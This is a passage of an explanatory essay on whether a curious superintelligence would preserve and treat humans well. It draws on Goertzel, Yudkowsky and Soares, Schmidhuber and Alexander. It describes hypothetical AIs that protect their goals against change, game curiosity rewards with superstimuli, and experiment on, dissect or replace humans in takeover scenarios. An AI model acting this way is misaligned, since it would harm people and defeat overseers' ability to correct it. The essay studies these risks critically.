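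The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also sees no reason to expect a mind that understands the universe broadly and deeply to have utterly narrow goals. He bases this on how minds develop. His *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. Goertzel thinks they mistake intelligence for pure optimization, the pursuit of the highest score on some fixed measure. He describes advanced AI systems as "open-ended intelligences" that organise themselves, change along with their surroundings, and seek both to survive and to become more than they were. He expects such a mind to tend toward complexity and nuance as it improves itself.

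The theorists David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas use the phrase "open-ended intelligence" more abstractly. Most definitions of intelligence take an agent and its goal as given and measure how well the agent achieves that goal. Weinbaum and Veitas treat intelligence as the process that forms the agent, along with its goals. They mainly propose an account of what intelligence is, while Goertzel predicts how advanced AI will behave.

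Engineers may have to build a kind of boredom into any capable agent for practical reasons, whether or not they care about its character. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and once it has repeated a phrase, another repetition becomes more likely, so it can get stuck. An agent that works alone for days needs some mechanism that detects when it is repeating itself and makes it try something else. Boredom may do this for people, over periods from minutes to years.

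### The orthogonality thesis

The main objection to all of these arguments is the orthogonality thesis, on which being intelligent does not tie an agent to any particular final goal. To plan, an agent has to predict what its actions would lead to, and it needs some standard for ranking the results. Better predictions tell it how to get what it ranks highly, but they don't tell it what to rank highly. The fact that a factory could make a million paperclips a day is as useful to a saboteur as to someone who wants paperclips. (The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot give anyone a motive, and Pinker appealed to Hume when he questioned Deutsch.)

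In theory, a designer could replace the scoring rule of an ideal agent such as AIXI or a knowledge-seeker with one that counts paperclips, and the resulting agent would be no less intelligent.

Goertzel accepts that such a mind is possible in theory, but he thinks it unlikely in practice. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of an AI safety organisation called the Singularity Institute, Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis". It holds that intelligence and goals depend closely on each other in the real world, so a superintelligence would be much more likely to have some goals than others. Goertzel thought Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi was improbable, because the task needs so little intelligence. If someone built such a machine and connected it to the real world,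 he expected it to end up with a less idiotic goal.

A reader of the dialogue pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on mathematical subjects like pi. They look for patterns in its digits, prove theorems about it, invent faster ways to compute it and build supercomputers to do so. This is a good reply because such people are curious by any ordinary standard. A mind with a narrow goal can find interesting problems to work on for a very long time, so a rich intellectual life doesn't prove that its goal is broad.

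Muehlhauser asked why an intelligent system would ever decide that its final goal was stupid. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi has a reason to protect that goal, because it would calculate fewer digits if it came to want something else. Goertzel answered that it may not be useful to describe a superhuman mind as optimizing anything. He said a dog that thought of humans only as eaters and maters would be right but would miss most of what they do. Humans may also miss most of what a superintelligence does, but if they can't describe what it would do, they can't count on it to drop a bad goal.

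In 2025 Goertzel added some evidence, noting that mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. Mammals also feed and protect their young, though, so evolution would have favoured warmth in them even if they had been no more intelligent than reptiles. He also cites language models, whose behaviour developers can influence through training. But if training can give a model one set of values, it could presumably give an equally capable model a different set, which is close to what the orthogonality thesis claims.

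Goertzel is right that the thesis doesn't predict what people will build, since nobody will pick a mind at random from all possible minds. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI to have very complicated preferences that are only loosely related to what its developers trained it for. Both sides think that an AI with one trivial aim, such as making paperclips, is unlikely, but they disagree about whether its more complicated aims would be any better for people.

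The argument that curiosity would help often runs together three claims:

- intelligence brings curiosity with it;
- an AI that had curiosity would keep it;
- curiosity about facts leads a mind to revise its goals.

Musk wants developers to build curiosity into AI, so his plan could work even if intelligence does not produce curiosity on its own. The AI would still have to remain curious. It would also have to get other aims from somewhere, because an agent that wants only knowledge is itself single-minded.

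### Finding things out without curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence would investigate the world, since it could not predict or control much otherwise, but they deny that it would have to enjoy doing so. It could instead calculate the value of information, meaning how much a piece of knowledge is likely to improve its later decisions. They therefore reject as a false dilemma the common assumption that a mind either delights in discovery or never looks into anything.

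Suppose a paperclip maker can mine one of two hills. The first holds 60 tonnes of iron. The second holds either 100 tonnes or none, with equal chances. If the machine has to choose now, it should mine the first hill, because the second offers only 50 tonnes on average. If it can survey the second hill first, it will find 100 tonnes half the time, and it can fall back on the first hill otherwise. The survey is therefore worth

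(½ × 100 + ½ × 60) − 60 = 20 tonnes

and the machine should pay for it if it costs less than that. It would pay nothing to learn how old the rocks are, unless their age was a clue to the iron. A geologist might want to know anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could decide which oddities to investigate without feeling curious. They are answering the objection that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't foresee, so a calculating machine would apparently miss buried treasure that a curious person might find by digging at an odd patch of ground. They reply that people already have a rough sense of which oddities are worth checking. A strange squawking in the bathroom makes you very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes you slightly curious, and the fact that your hand is still attached in the morning doesn't interest you at all. A machine could study past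 cases where idle investigation led to something valuable, and adopt a policy of always checking the squawking and checking the ground when that takes little effort. It might do this better than we do. For a long time, people were satisfied that an angry Thor threw the lightning, and many students today are bored by the mathematics that explains it, although the mathematics is far more useful.

This shows that a sufficiently intelligent agent need not love discovery for its own sake, but not that the AIs people build will lack that love. The best reason to think they might have it comes from human history. Exploring helped our ancestors survive, but people now want to find things out even when it gains them nothing. A drive to explore is also much simpler than a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. An animal, or a neural network early in training, may be unable to do that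 calculation, but it can learn that unfamiliar things are often worth investigating. By the time it can do the calculation, it may already like unfamiliar things.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may acquire terminal drives in this way, "just like humans did". They add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, probably different from human curiosity. That seems right, because a drive acquired in training would reflect what the training rewarded. An agent that learned to explore by fixing software might enjoy unusual error messages but have no interest in history or whales.

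Intelligence brings a habit of inquiry, and curiosity for its own sake may come with it, depending on how developers train the system. Training would also produce other drives, which is another reason to doubt that an AI would end up with a single narrow goal. But an AI with many goals might still not care about people. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that wants 200 different things, including an odd sort of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly, but nothing that involves people.

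### Exploration that ends

If an AI explores only because exploring is useful, it will stop when exploring is no longer useful. A standard problem shows how soon that can happen. An agent must choose between two levers a million times. Each pull gives a random reward, and one lever gives 0.1 points more on average. The rewards from each lever have a standard deviation of 1, ten times the difference between the averages, so a few pulls reveal almost nothing about which lever is better.

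A textbook rule called explore-then-commit tells the agent to pull each lever m times, compare the averages, and pull the better-looking lever from then on. If n is the total number of pulls and Δ is the difference between the average payoffs, the first stage costs mΔ points, because the agent spends m pulls on the worse lever. The chance that it then picks the wrong lever is at most e^(−mΔ²/4), and a wrong choice costs at most nΔ points. The expected loss is therefore no more than

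mΔ + nΔe^(−mΔ²/4)

and this is smallest when

m = (4/Δ²) ln(nΔ²/4)

If Δ is 0.1 and n is a million, m is 400 × ln 2,500, which rounds up to 3,130. The agent explores for 6,260 pulls, about 0.6 percent of the total, and then pulls the same lever for the remaining 993,740. It loses 313 points on average by exploring, compared with the 50,000 it would have lost by switching between the levers to the end. The chance that it commits to the wrong lever is about 1 in 26,000.

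An agent with a longer future explores for longer, but exploration takes up a smaller share of its pulls. With ten million pulls, the rule has it try each of the two levers 4,051 times, or about 0.08 percent of the total for both together. It spends the rest repeating the same choice.

The rule assumes that the agent knows how many pulls it will get and how much the levers' payoffs differ, though not which lever is better. It also assumes that the payoffs never change and that the agent cares only about its total score. If it didn't know the size of the difference, a sensible agent would still try the worse-looking lever occasionally, but less and less often. If the payoffs drifted, it would have to keep checking indefinitely. The real world is more like that, so a real AI would probably never stop investigating entirely. But it would be investigating which lever pays more, and no result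 would give it a reason to stop pursuing the score. A powerful enough AI could also stop much of the drift by taking control of whatever caused it.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same pattern on a much larger scale. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use, though they don't expect a real AI to want cheesecake. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, never exactly the same one twice. Once the improvements become tiny, it turns the other 999,999,999 galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time. An observer during the first million years would have seen it constantly trying something new, and might have concluded that it would never settle for one thing.

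The example assumes that the AI's taste stays fixed once learned and that the AI doesn't value variety for its own sake. If the AI liked each cheesecake less after eating many similar ones, it would keep looking for new recipes. So the outcome depends on whether something like boredom is part of what the AI wants.

### Boredom

*In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities most important to a good future. Yudkowsky thinks that evolution gave us boredom because it made us explore, and that we now want continual novelty for its own sake. An agent that never had this preference would have no reason to adopt it.

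Human boredom is also selective. Playing the same level of *Super Mario Bros.* forever should bore you, even if the colours changed slightly each time. But you don't get bored with breathing, and you shouldn't get bored with changing your beliefs when the evidence changes, or with caring more about minds than about paperclips. Yudkowsky proposes that boredom should apply to mid-level choices, such as which game to play or which problem to work on, but not to the most basic processes or the highest-level values.

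This weakens the engineering argument. An agent that can detect loops will give up a method that isn't working, but it has no reason to give up the goal. If a paperclip maker became bored with one kind of factory, it could design another. Someone also has to decide what counts as repetition. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who find a game fresh as long as the pixels are a slightly different shade, and a loop detector could likewise count a paperclip as new if it is slightly longer than the last.

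Boredom could free an AI from a narrow goal only if the AI could get bored with its highest-level values, which would also be dangerous. Yudkowsky describes a scientist who is discovering the laws of physics, gets bored with basing beliefs on observation, and decides to believe anything said on 4chan, an anonymous message board. An AI that could get bored in this way might lose interest in paperclips, but also in being honest or keeping people alive.

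One reader doubted that humans are as easily bored as Yudkowsky thinks. The reader argued that many people are happy to succeed in the same way year after year, and buy a new car every year to show their status, without wanting to learn anything from it. If this is right, boredom does not reliably prevent repetition even in humans.

### Whether an AI would keep its curiosity

Even if developers managed to give an AI curiosity for its own sake, Yudkowsky and Soares think it might replace this with a calculation of the value of information, which would serve the same purpose without the distraction of useless puzzle games. They argue that, to an AI that investigates things only because it is useful, a pill that made it feel curious would be like a pill that made you love opening car doors. You open car doors to get in and out. Enjoying it wouldn't help you buy groceries, and might even keep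 you in the car park, opening and closing the door.

But another of their examples suggests that an AI that is already curious would stay that way. They imagine an AI that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes and could alter itself to want happiness instead. It knows that it would be glad afterwards, but it refuses because it judges the change by what it wants now, and the change would lead to fewer cubes. If discovery is one of the things an AI wants, it would keep its curiosity for the same reason.

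Suppose an AI values both cubes and discoveries, and expects to earn 60 points from cubes and 40 from discoveries. If it deleted its curiosity, it would put everything into cubes and earn 90. It would be content with that afterward, but it makes the decision using its current values, by which 100 points is better than 90. Even if it could earn 110 from cubes alone, it could make more cubes without deleting its curiosity.

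This protection covers only drives that the AI endorses. A person who keeps clicking on puzzle games against their better judgement may install software to block them, and an AI could similarly block a leftover exploratory habit. Developers might also remove the drive, as they already phase out some of the curiosity bonuses used to train language models.

An AI would therefore probably keep its curiosity if curiosity is one of its final goals. It could still put very little effort into curiosity if the same effort would achieve more toward its other goals.

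### Whether learning facts changes goals

The remaining claim is that a mind curious about the world will come to question what it wants. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, written around 2021 under the handle EpistemicHope, examines this claim for "critical rationalists", people who share Deutsch's and Popper's view of knowledge. It grants that an advanced AI's goals would be ideas stored in its memory like any others, and that they would change over time. It also grants that they might change more easily than a person's, since the AI could edit its own code.

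EpistemicHope objects that criticism needs a standard. A college student who plans to become a doctor might ask whether the work would make him happy, how much it pays, how many lives he would save, or whether he only wants to please his parents. Each question tests his goal against something else he cares about. If someone told him to spend his life painting things orange so that the world would contain more orange things, the reasoning would be valid, but he would ignore it because he doesn't care how many orange things there are. He can question his other goals too, such as wanting money, but he would still have to judge them by something he values.

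Deutsch's electricity example has the same structure. An inventor can switch from steam to solar power and back and still want only electricity. The example shows that a creative machine must be able to change its intermediate goals, but not that its final goal must change. A paperclip maker could criticise everything it did by how many paperclips it produced, and learning more about the world would make it better at producing them.

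A mind with several goals, unlike a mind with only one, can use one goal to criticise another. This ability depends on how many goals it has, and an AI could have many goals without being especially curious, or be very curious with only one. Deutsch does not rely on curiosity. When Pinker suggested that an AI would want freedom only if someone had programmed an exploratory drive or some other drive into it, Deutsch replied that he didn't think exploratory drive was the issue.

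One good reply to EpistemicHope is that goals can change a lot through small steps. The student might go into finance to give money to malaria charities, come to love finance, and stop giving. EpistemicHope isn't sure whether an agent could lose all of its original goals this way. If it could, those goals would be a poor guide to its later ones.

The other reply is that a fact can undermine a goal directly. Someone who has devoted their life to pleasing a god and then stops believing in any god has to find something else to live for. An AI could find that one of its goals depended on a similar mistake. But trivial goals, such as making paperclips, are the least exposed to this. An AI is unlikely to discover that paperclips don't exist. It is much more likely to discover that "understanding" or "human flourishing" is less clear than it seemed, so learning could unsettle the goals people would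 want it to keep without affecting the trivial ones.

Deutsch's own account of prehistory also counts against the idea that creative minds will outgrow their aims. He argues that our ancestors could think as creatively as we can, but that for hundreds of thousands of years almost nobody invented anything, because their cultures suppressed any wish to do things differently. He takes this to show that thwarted creativity leads to stagnation, and that a failed attempt at an artificial general intelligence would stagnate too. Yet he also writes that these people quickly became the top predators. They did so with crude knowledge and with aims that hardly changed from one generation to the next.

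An AI that can reason its way out of wanting to make paperclips can also reason its way out of caring about people, so the freedom to revise goals doesn't favour good ones. Deutsch accepts that artificial general intelligences could be as dangerous as humans, and he proposes to make them safe through their upbringing, with full rights and a place in an open society. He told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. But children are born with human drives that parents and teachers can build on, while an AI would have only the drives its training gave it.

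## Whether a curious AI would keep humans, and how it would treat them

Even if developers build a powerful AI that always wants to understand the universe, it would still have to choose what to study and how. Musk's argument works only if the AI prefers keeping people alive to anything else it could do with the planet, and studies them in a way that leaves them free and well.

### Humans, rocks and robots

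Few people dispute that humans are more interesting than Mars, but an AI that could rebuild a planet could replace humans with something other than rocks. When Patel raised this objection, Musk replied that by replacing them the AI would lose a unique subject and gain only a few more identical robots.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why the robots would have to be identical, since an AI that cares about variety can make them different. Patel had already suggested a future in which a million kinds of robot spread across their own star systems while humans stayed on Earth. Musk didn't object, and added only that humans would not control that future.

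Patel's picture supports Musk's argument more than it seems to. An AI with a galaxy to work with could keep humans even if other things interested it more, because they take up only one planet. It would only have to prefer them to whatever it would build there instead, after it had built everything it wanted more. If the millionth kind of robot teaches it almost nothing new, a planet of humans could easily be worth more than the next kind. But if it can keep inventing kinds that teach it as much as the first did, humans will always be competing with a new invention.

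Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to find its own inventions more interesting than humans. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another supplement to their book, they argue that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human. There are so many possible minds that it would be a coincidence if ours were the most rewarding. Humans do have the advantage of being an independent example of intelligence, whereas the AI would already know how its robots worked because it built them. However, it could also get minds it hadn't designed by running its own evolution in a closed environment.

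Mowshowitz also points out that Musk moves between two goals, understanding the universe and seeing interesting things happen. An AI that wanted only to understand might prefer a simpler universe. For example, the question of where humanity is going is easiest to answer if humanity is going nowhere. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might empty the solar system to be sure it knew every fact about it.

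How much this threatens people depends on whether the AI tries to maximize the share of facts it knows or the number it learns. The goal "understand the universe" could mean either. Suppose there are 100 facts to know and the AI knows 60 of them. Destroying the source of 30 unknown facts would raise its share from 60 percent to 60 out of 70, or 86 percent, but would also leave it 30 fewer facts to learn. The ideal knowledge-seekers described earlier count what they learn, so they have no such reason to destroy things.

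### Schmidhuber's forecasts

Jürgen Schmidhuber has predicted for years that AIs will be interested in people, but he usually adds that this interest may not last. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said they would be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation, but much more interested in other AIs in the long run. In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American's former blog network, he wrote that some AIs would stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understood it, but that most would prefer the opportunities in space. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, he said they would lose interest "like anybody who loses interest in things he understands."

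Some of his later remarks leave out the limit. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that AI scientists would be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. According to the description of a podcast episode, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), they would also be motivated to protect life. But an interest in one's origins is largely an interest in the past. Historians can be fascinated by the Roman Empire without wanting one to exist today, and an AI with good enough records might be interested in humans without wanting to keep them.

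There is good reason to expect a curious AI's interest in humans to be strong at first. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that the most interesting objects help a learner make sense of what it already has in memory. An AI trained on human writing has a great deal of human work in memory, so learning how people think could explain much of it at once.

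Schmidhuber doesn't rely on this interest to keep people safe. He expects AIs to leave Earth because space has a billion times more sunlight. He told The Hindu that beings have reason to fear each other when they share goals and must fight over them. He added that there are still lots of frogs, although people are much smarter than they are. He also conceded that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some they didn't know existed.

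His own forecasts make an accident like that easy to imagine. In the Scientific American essay, the AIs that move into space build self-copying factories and "transform the solar system". People on Earth would depend on the same Sun as those factories. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he also predicted that there would be many AIs whose goals partly conflict with those of humans, and that physics and the supply of resources would determine which goals spread. In that competition, an AI that set resources aside for people out of curiosity would have slightly less to compete with than one that didn't.

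### Things that would satisfy curiosity better than people

In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber proposed giving a superintelligent AI the overriding goal of finding simple explanations for everything it observed. Science finds simple explanations, and he thought art also appeals to a taste for simplicity, so such an AI would value both and see humans as natural allies.

Yudkowsky objected in the question period, and he and Soares repeat the objection in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another of their online supplements. The AI could build devices that each turn a short secret number, called a seed, into a long stream of digits that looks random. After the AI had recorded the stream, the device would reveal the seed, which would give the AI a simple explanation for the whole stream. The AI could do this thousands or millions of times more often than it could learn something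 from a conversation with a human.

Suppose a device produces a million bits from a seed of 256 bits. Until the AI sees the seed, it has to store all million bits. Afterwards it needs only the seed and the short program that generated the stream. If we ignore the length of that program, Schmidhuber's formula for compression progress pays

1,000,000 − 256 = 999,744 bits

and the AI can start on the next device.

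An agent rewarded for information gain would get much less from this, because all it has really learned is the seed, which is worth at most 256 bits. But it could still manufacture secrets. If it cares about facts such as which number is in a box, it could have a machine seal random numbers in boxes and then open them one after another. Each of the main formulas for curiosity has some equally dull way to satisfy it:

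| What the reward measures | What a powerful agent could build |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations | A display that never shows the same pattern twice |
| Prediction error | A television showing static |
| Information gain | A machine that seals random numbers in boxes and opens them |
| Compression progress | Devices that produce a stream of digits and then reveal the seed |
| Empowerment | A panel with a vast number of buttons, each lighting a different lamp |

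Alexander calls such a thing a "curiosity-superstimulus". A superstimulus triggers a drive more strongly than the things the drive was meant for, as sweets do for a taste that evolved for fruit. His example is random noise, which is more complex than humans by some mathematical measures. An AI curious about complexity in this sense might behave well in training, when it could choose only between people and moon rocks, and later replace people with noise. He says this scenario is exaggerated, but he wouldn't be surprised if most formal definitions of curiosity had a flaw of this kind.

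Yudkowsky and Soares think people overlook these solutions because they imagine how a human would pursue the goal. They describe an experiment from the late 1970s in which the biologist Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with low population growth. Some beetles got worse at laying eggs, some took longer to grow up, and some became cannibals that preferred larvae. None learned to eat less, which is the solution a person might have hoped for. The experiment provides little direct evidence about AI, but it shows that a process can satisfy a goal in ways that the people who set it would not have chosen.

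Developers could try to close the loophole with the sealed test described earlier, since devices that the agent built itself wouldn't help it predict a fixed set of hidden examples. But the reward from this test eventually runs out. Developers could keep adding new examples from human life, and that might work, but the AI's interest in people would then come from the developers' choice of examples. Musk argued that it would follow from curiosity itself.

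### Whether the interest would last

Alexander suggests that a curious AI might let humans flourish for a while to see what would happen, and then want to learn something else. He compares it to scientists who have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats out of curiosity, then gone back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. After a thousand years, he says, the AI might find sentient lizard-people more interesting.

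Herrmann and Schmidhuber give a mathematical reason to expect interest to fade. They proved that when a learner keeps searching for a shorter description of fixed data, its expected progress falls exponentially with the time since its last breakthrough. They found the same trend in experiments with three simple kinds of computing system. An AI that followed this rule might abandon a subject before fully understanding it, because a long period without discoveries would be evidence that little was left to find.

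Later in his interview with Patel, while discussing something else, Musk suggested that our universe may be a simulation, and that whoever runs it would end it if it became boring, as people do with their own simulations. "As long as we're interesting, they'll keep paying the bills," he said. If an AI kept people around only out of curiosity, their survival would likewise depend on staying interesting to it.

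The best reply is that people keep inventing new technologies, languages and religions, so an AI that understood everyone alive today still wouldn't know what music people will like in 200 years. It might not be able to work this out in advance, either. Rule 110, one of the systems in Herrmann and Schmidhuber's experiments, shows why. It is a row of black and white cells that all update at once, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The cell becomes white if all three are black, all three are white, or only the left one is black. Otherwise it becomes black. Despite this simple rule, the system can carry out any computation that a computer can, so there is no general method for predicting what a pattern will eventually do. Often the only way to find out is to run it. If human history is like this, an AI could understand people perfectly and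 still have to watch them to find out what they would do.

This reply works only if the AI is curious about outcomes. An AI that wants to discover laws would lose interest in Rule 110 once it knew the rule, because the later rows would teach it no new law. An AI that wants to know how things turn out would keep watching, but it would have the same reason to follow every storm on Jupiter. People would stay interesting only if the AI cared about human outcomes in particular or kept learning general things from human history. It could plausibly keep learning from human history for a long time, though nobody knows how long.

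An AI that wasn't sure whether people still had something to teach it would also have a reason not to destroy them, because extinction is irreversible. That reason is weaker if the AI can store everyone's DNA and detailed brain scans, because it could then bring people back if it later needed them.

### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Even a slight interest in people might be enough for an AI to keep them, if doing so takes very few resources. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for the Earth and lose very little energy.

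In September 2024, Yudkowsky replied to people who expected superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. He put that fortune at $170 billion, which makes the fraction about $77. Arnault can easily afford to give you $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Even if he spent all his money on random things that cost $77 each, he would run out before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more possible things to buy than that.

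This is a good argument about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. A curious AI is somewhat different because it could learn from people in return for the sunlight it gave up. Suppose it uses all the Sun's light, learns 10²⁰ bits a year, and would learn proportionally more with more energy. Earth's share of the light would then let it learn about 4.5 × 10¹⁰ bits a year, or roughly six bits for each of eight billion people. It could probably learn more than that about someone from a short conversation. But if the AI learns 10³⁰ bits a year, each person would have to teach it 57 billion bits a year to make up for the lost light. Both rates are made up, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Sparing the Earth would take so little of the Sun's light that human survival is more plausible, but not guaranteed.

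A curious AI could also lose so much interest in people that it stops keeping them, even though doing so takes few resources. Suppose, very generously, that studying people at first teaches the AI as much as everything else it could do with the whole Sun, and that each century without a discovery halves what it expects to learn from them. After 32 such centuries, that expectation has fallen by a factor of 4.3 billion, and the AI could learn more by using Earth's sunlight for something else.

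An AI might have to give up much more to keep humans if it wanted the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed depends on its energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI could not turn the Sun into computers and also leave it shining, but it could give people artificial light. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so, as Yudkowsky notes, 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone alive, which is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But this would only keep their bodies running, and the way of keeping people alive that uses the least energy may be very far from a life that any of them would want.

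### Experiments, simulations and dissection

Alexander sums up his objection with the example of fruit flies, which fascinate plenty of researchers and usually come to a bad end in the laboratory. Fruit flies are cheap and breed quickly, so they are easy to replace. Scientists are at least as curious about whales. They treat whales much better because they and many other people think it matters what happens to a whale, not because they are curious about them.

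The example also shows that an interest in a species protects only as many individuals as the research needs. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a poll of 10,000 has one of about one point. Polling the other eight billion would add little. An AI that wanted to know what humans are like in general could learn most of it from a small city. It would need more people if it was interested in individual lives or in how whole civilisations develop, but probably not everyone.

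Alexander also suggests that the AI might find both flourishing and suffering interesting, so that it lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. This sounds like a joke, but equal groups really are the most efficient design for many experiments. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the difference between them is

σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where σ is the amount of variation between people and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 1,000 people, two groups of 500 give an error of 0.06σ. Groups of 990 and 10 give an error of 0.32σ, about five times as large. An AI that wanted only to learn would therefore choose the equal split.

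With billions of people available, the AI could get a precise answer from much smaller groups. It might also not need to make anyone suffer, because it could study the plenty of suffering that already exists. But then it would have no reason to reduce that suffering and might have a reason not to. A cure for malaria, for example, would end the chance to study how malaria shapes a society.

Simulation could make people unnecessary. The AI might study a few thousand humans, work out the basic principles, and then simulate people in whatever situations interested it. Alexander compares the simplest kind of simulation to the computer game *SimCity*, whose citizens have little more than preferences about traffic. But a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. If the AI misunderstood grief, its simulated people would grieve in the wrong way, and it would need real people to discover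 the mistake. That is a reason to keep some people around, but perhaps only for occasional checks, and it weakens as the simulations improve. A detailed enough simulation might also be conscious. Alexander doesn't know whether it would be, and he thinks the AI wouldn't care, so experimenting on simulated people instead of real ones might still cause suffering.

Alexander imagines the AI first learning those basic principles by dissecting people. Dissection teaches a lot about how a body works, but it makes it impossible to learn what that person would have done next. A very advanced AI could probably learn the same things with harmless scanners, just as doctors now use scans for much of what once required surgery. Greater ability makes harmful methods less necessary, which is one of the better reasons for optimism. But an AI that didn't mind killing people would still do it whenever that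 was easier.

Alexander's prediction combines several of these cases. He expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, destroy the originals because they are inconvenient, run simulations until it has learned what it wants to know about intelligent life, and finally take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. Destroying the originals is the weakest step, since sparing them would take so few resources, but curiosity alone doesn't rule it out.

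### Records and reserves

An AI that valued humanity's place in its history could keep a record of people without keeping anyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it preserving our brains in amber, or storing a file of how our atoms were arranged. The most plausible story they know of in which humans continue after superintelligence is that the AI eventually meets aliens who buy a copy of the record and run digital humans for their own purposes.

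Musk's argument gives the AI a reason to prefer living people to a record, because a record can't show how humanity would have developed. His comparison with chimpanzees suggests how the AI might treat those people. When Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe and aren't expanding the chimpanzees' territory, Musk replied that humans have chosen not to exterminate chimpanzees.

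The comparison is less reassuring than Musk suggests. Chimpanzees are endangered because people hunt them and clear their forests, mostly without wanting to wipe them out. Human curiosity has sometimes harmed them too, as when researchers spent decades infecting captive chimpanzees with hepatitis viruses. The people who set up reserves often find chimpanzees fascinating, but they also care about them and think it would be wrong to let them die out. An AI that was only fascinated by humans might protect them, experiment on them, or both.

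In a reserve, someone else also makes the important decisions. Chimpanzees have no say in where the boundary goes or whether a mining company gets to move it. Humans in a reserve might have good lives and a lot of freedom in daily matters, but they probably couldn't build a rival AI, or leave if their keeper objected.

### Watching without interfering

A curious AI could have a scientific reason to leave people alone. People act differently when they know someone is watching, and an observer who changes a society can no longer find out how it would have developed otherwise. Humanity is also the only civilisation we know of, and an AI that spoiled it with a careless experiment couldn't replace it. So a patient AI might watch from a distance, much as a biologist might hide near a nest and avoid touching the eggs.

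A related argument is that an AI interested in what people come up with should also want them to be free, since people who can start companies, found religions and argue with each other will probably surprise it more often than people who follow a set schedule. This seems to me the best version of Musk's case, because it gives the AI a reason to value freedom, which people value too.

Both arguments have limits. An AI that refused to interfere would also refuse to help. It would observe an epidemic or a nuclear war without intervening, and it would not cure a child's leukaemia because that would contaminate its data. It would also need to leave only some people undisturbed. It could keep one continent as a baseline, experiment on the others, and learn more from the comparison than it could by leaving everyone alone. Mowshowitz argues more generally that leaving humans alone to see what happens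 is unlikely to be the best way to get interesting results out of the universe.

He adds that if the AI shapes humanity to be as interesting as possible, people may not enjoy it. Wars, disasters and betrayals make good history, and novelists who want to keep readers interested don't usually give their characters easy lives. Both freedom and cruelty can produce surprises, so seeking surprises gives an AI no reason to prefer freedom.

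### Curiosity joined to care

An AI's interest in people is not enough to ensure their wellbeing. It also has to care how their lives go, including those of people who have nothing left to teach it. Keeping the Earth takes so few resources that even a little care might be enough for humans to survive, but it would not be enough to stop harmful experiments.

Suppose an AI is willing to give up λ bits of knowledge to prevent one unit of harm. It will run an experiment that teaches it b bits and does h units of harm only if

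b > λh

If λ is 1,000, the AI will run an experiment that does five units of harm only if it expects to learn more than 5,000 bits. Raising λ rules out more experiments, but as long as the AI weighs knowledge against harm in this way, a big enough discovery can justify any amount of harm.

Medicine has faced this problem with curious human researchers. After Nazi doctors carried out lethal experiments on prisoners, the judges who tried them at Nuremberg set out rules for research on people, beginning with the subject's voluntary consent. Under such a rule, the importance of the results can't make up for a lack of consent. An AI would need a similar limit that its curiosity can't override.

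Care doesn't guarantee freedom either, since a devoted zookeeper cares about the animals but keeps them locked up. For people to be free, the AI would also have to respect their choices, including those it thinks are bad for them or that make them less interesting to watch. Someone would then have to decide what counts as harm, and whose choice prevails when people want incompatible things. These are the moral questions that Musk hoped curiosity would let developers avoid. He told Patel that he would instruct Grok, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness," so he seems to accept that something has to be added to curiosity.

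Curiosity would still be useful to an AI that cared about people. The AI can't help them without finding out what they want, which they often don't know or can't explain. Similarly, a doctor who is curious about a patient's odd symptoms is more likely to find the disease. If the doctor also cares about the patient, they have a reason to continue the treatment even if their curiosity ends with the diagnosis.

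## Whether an AI would have a use for human work and judgement

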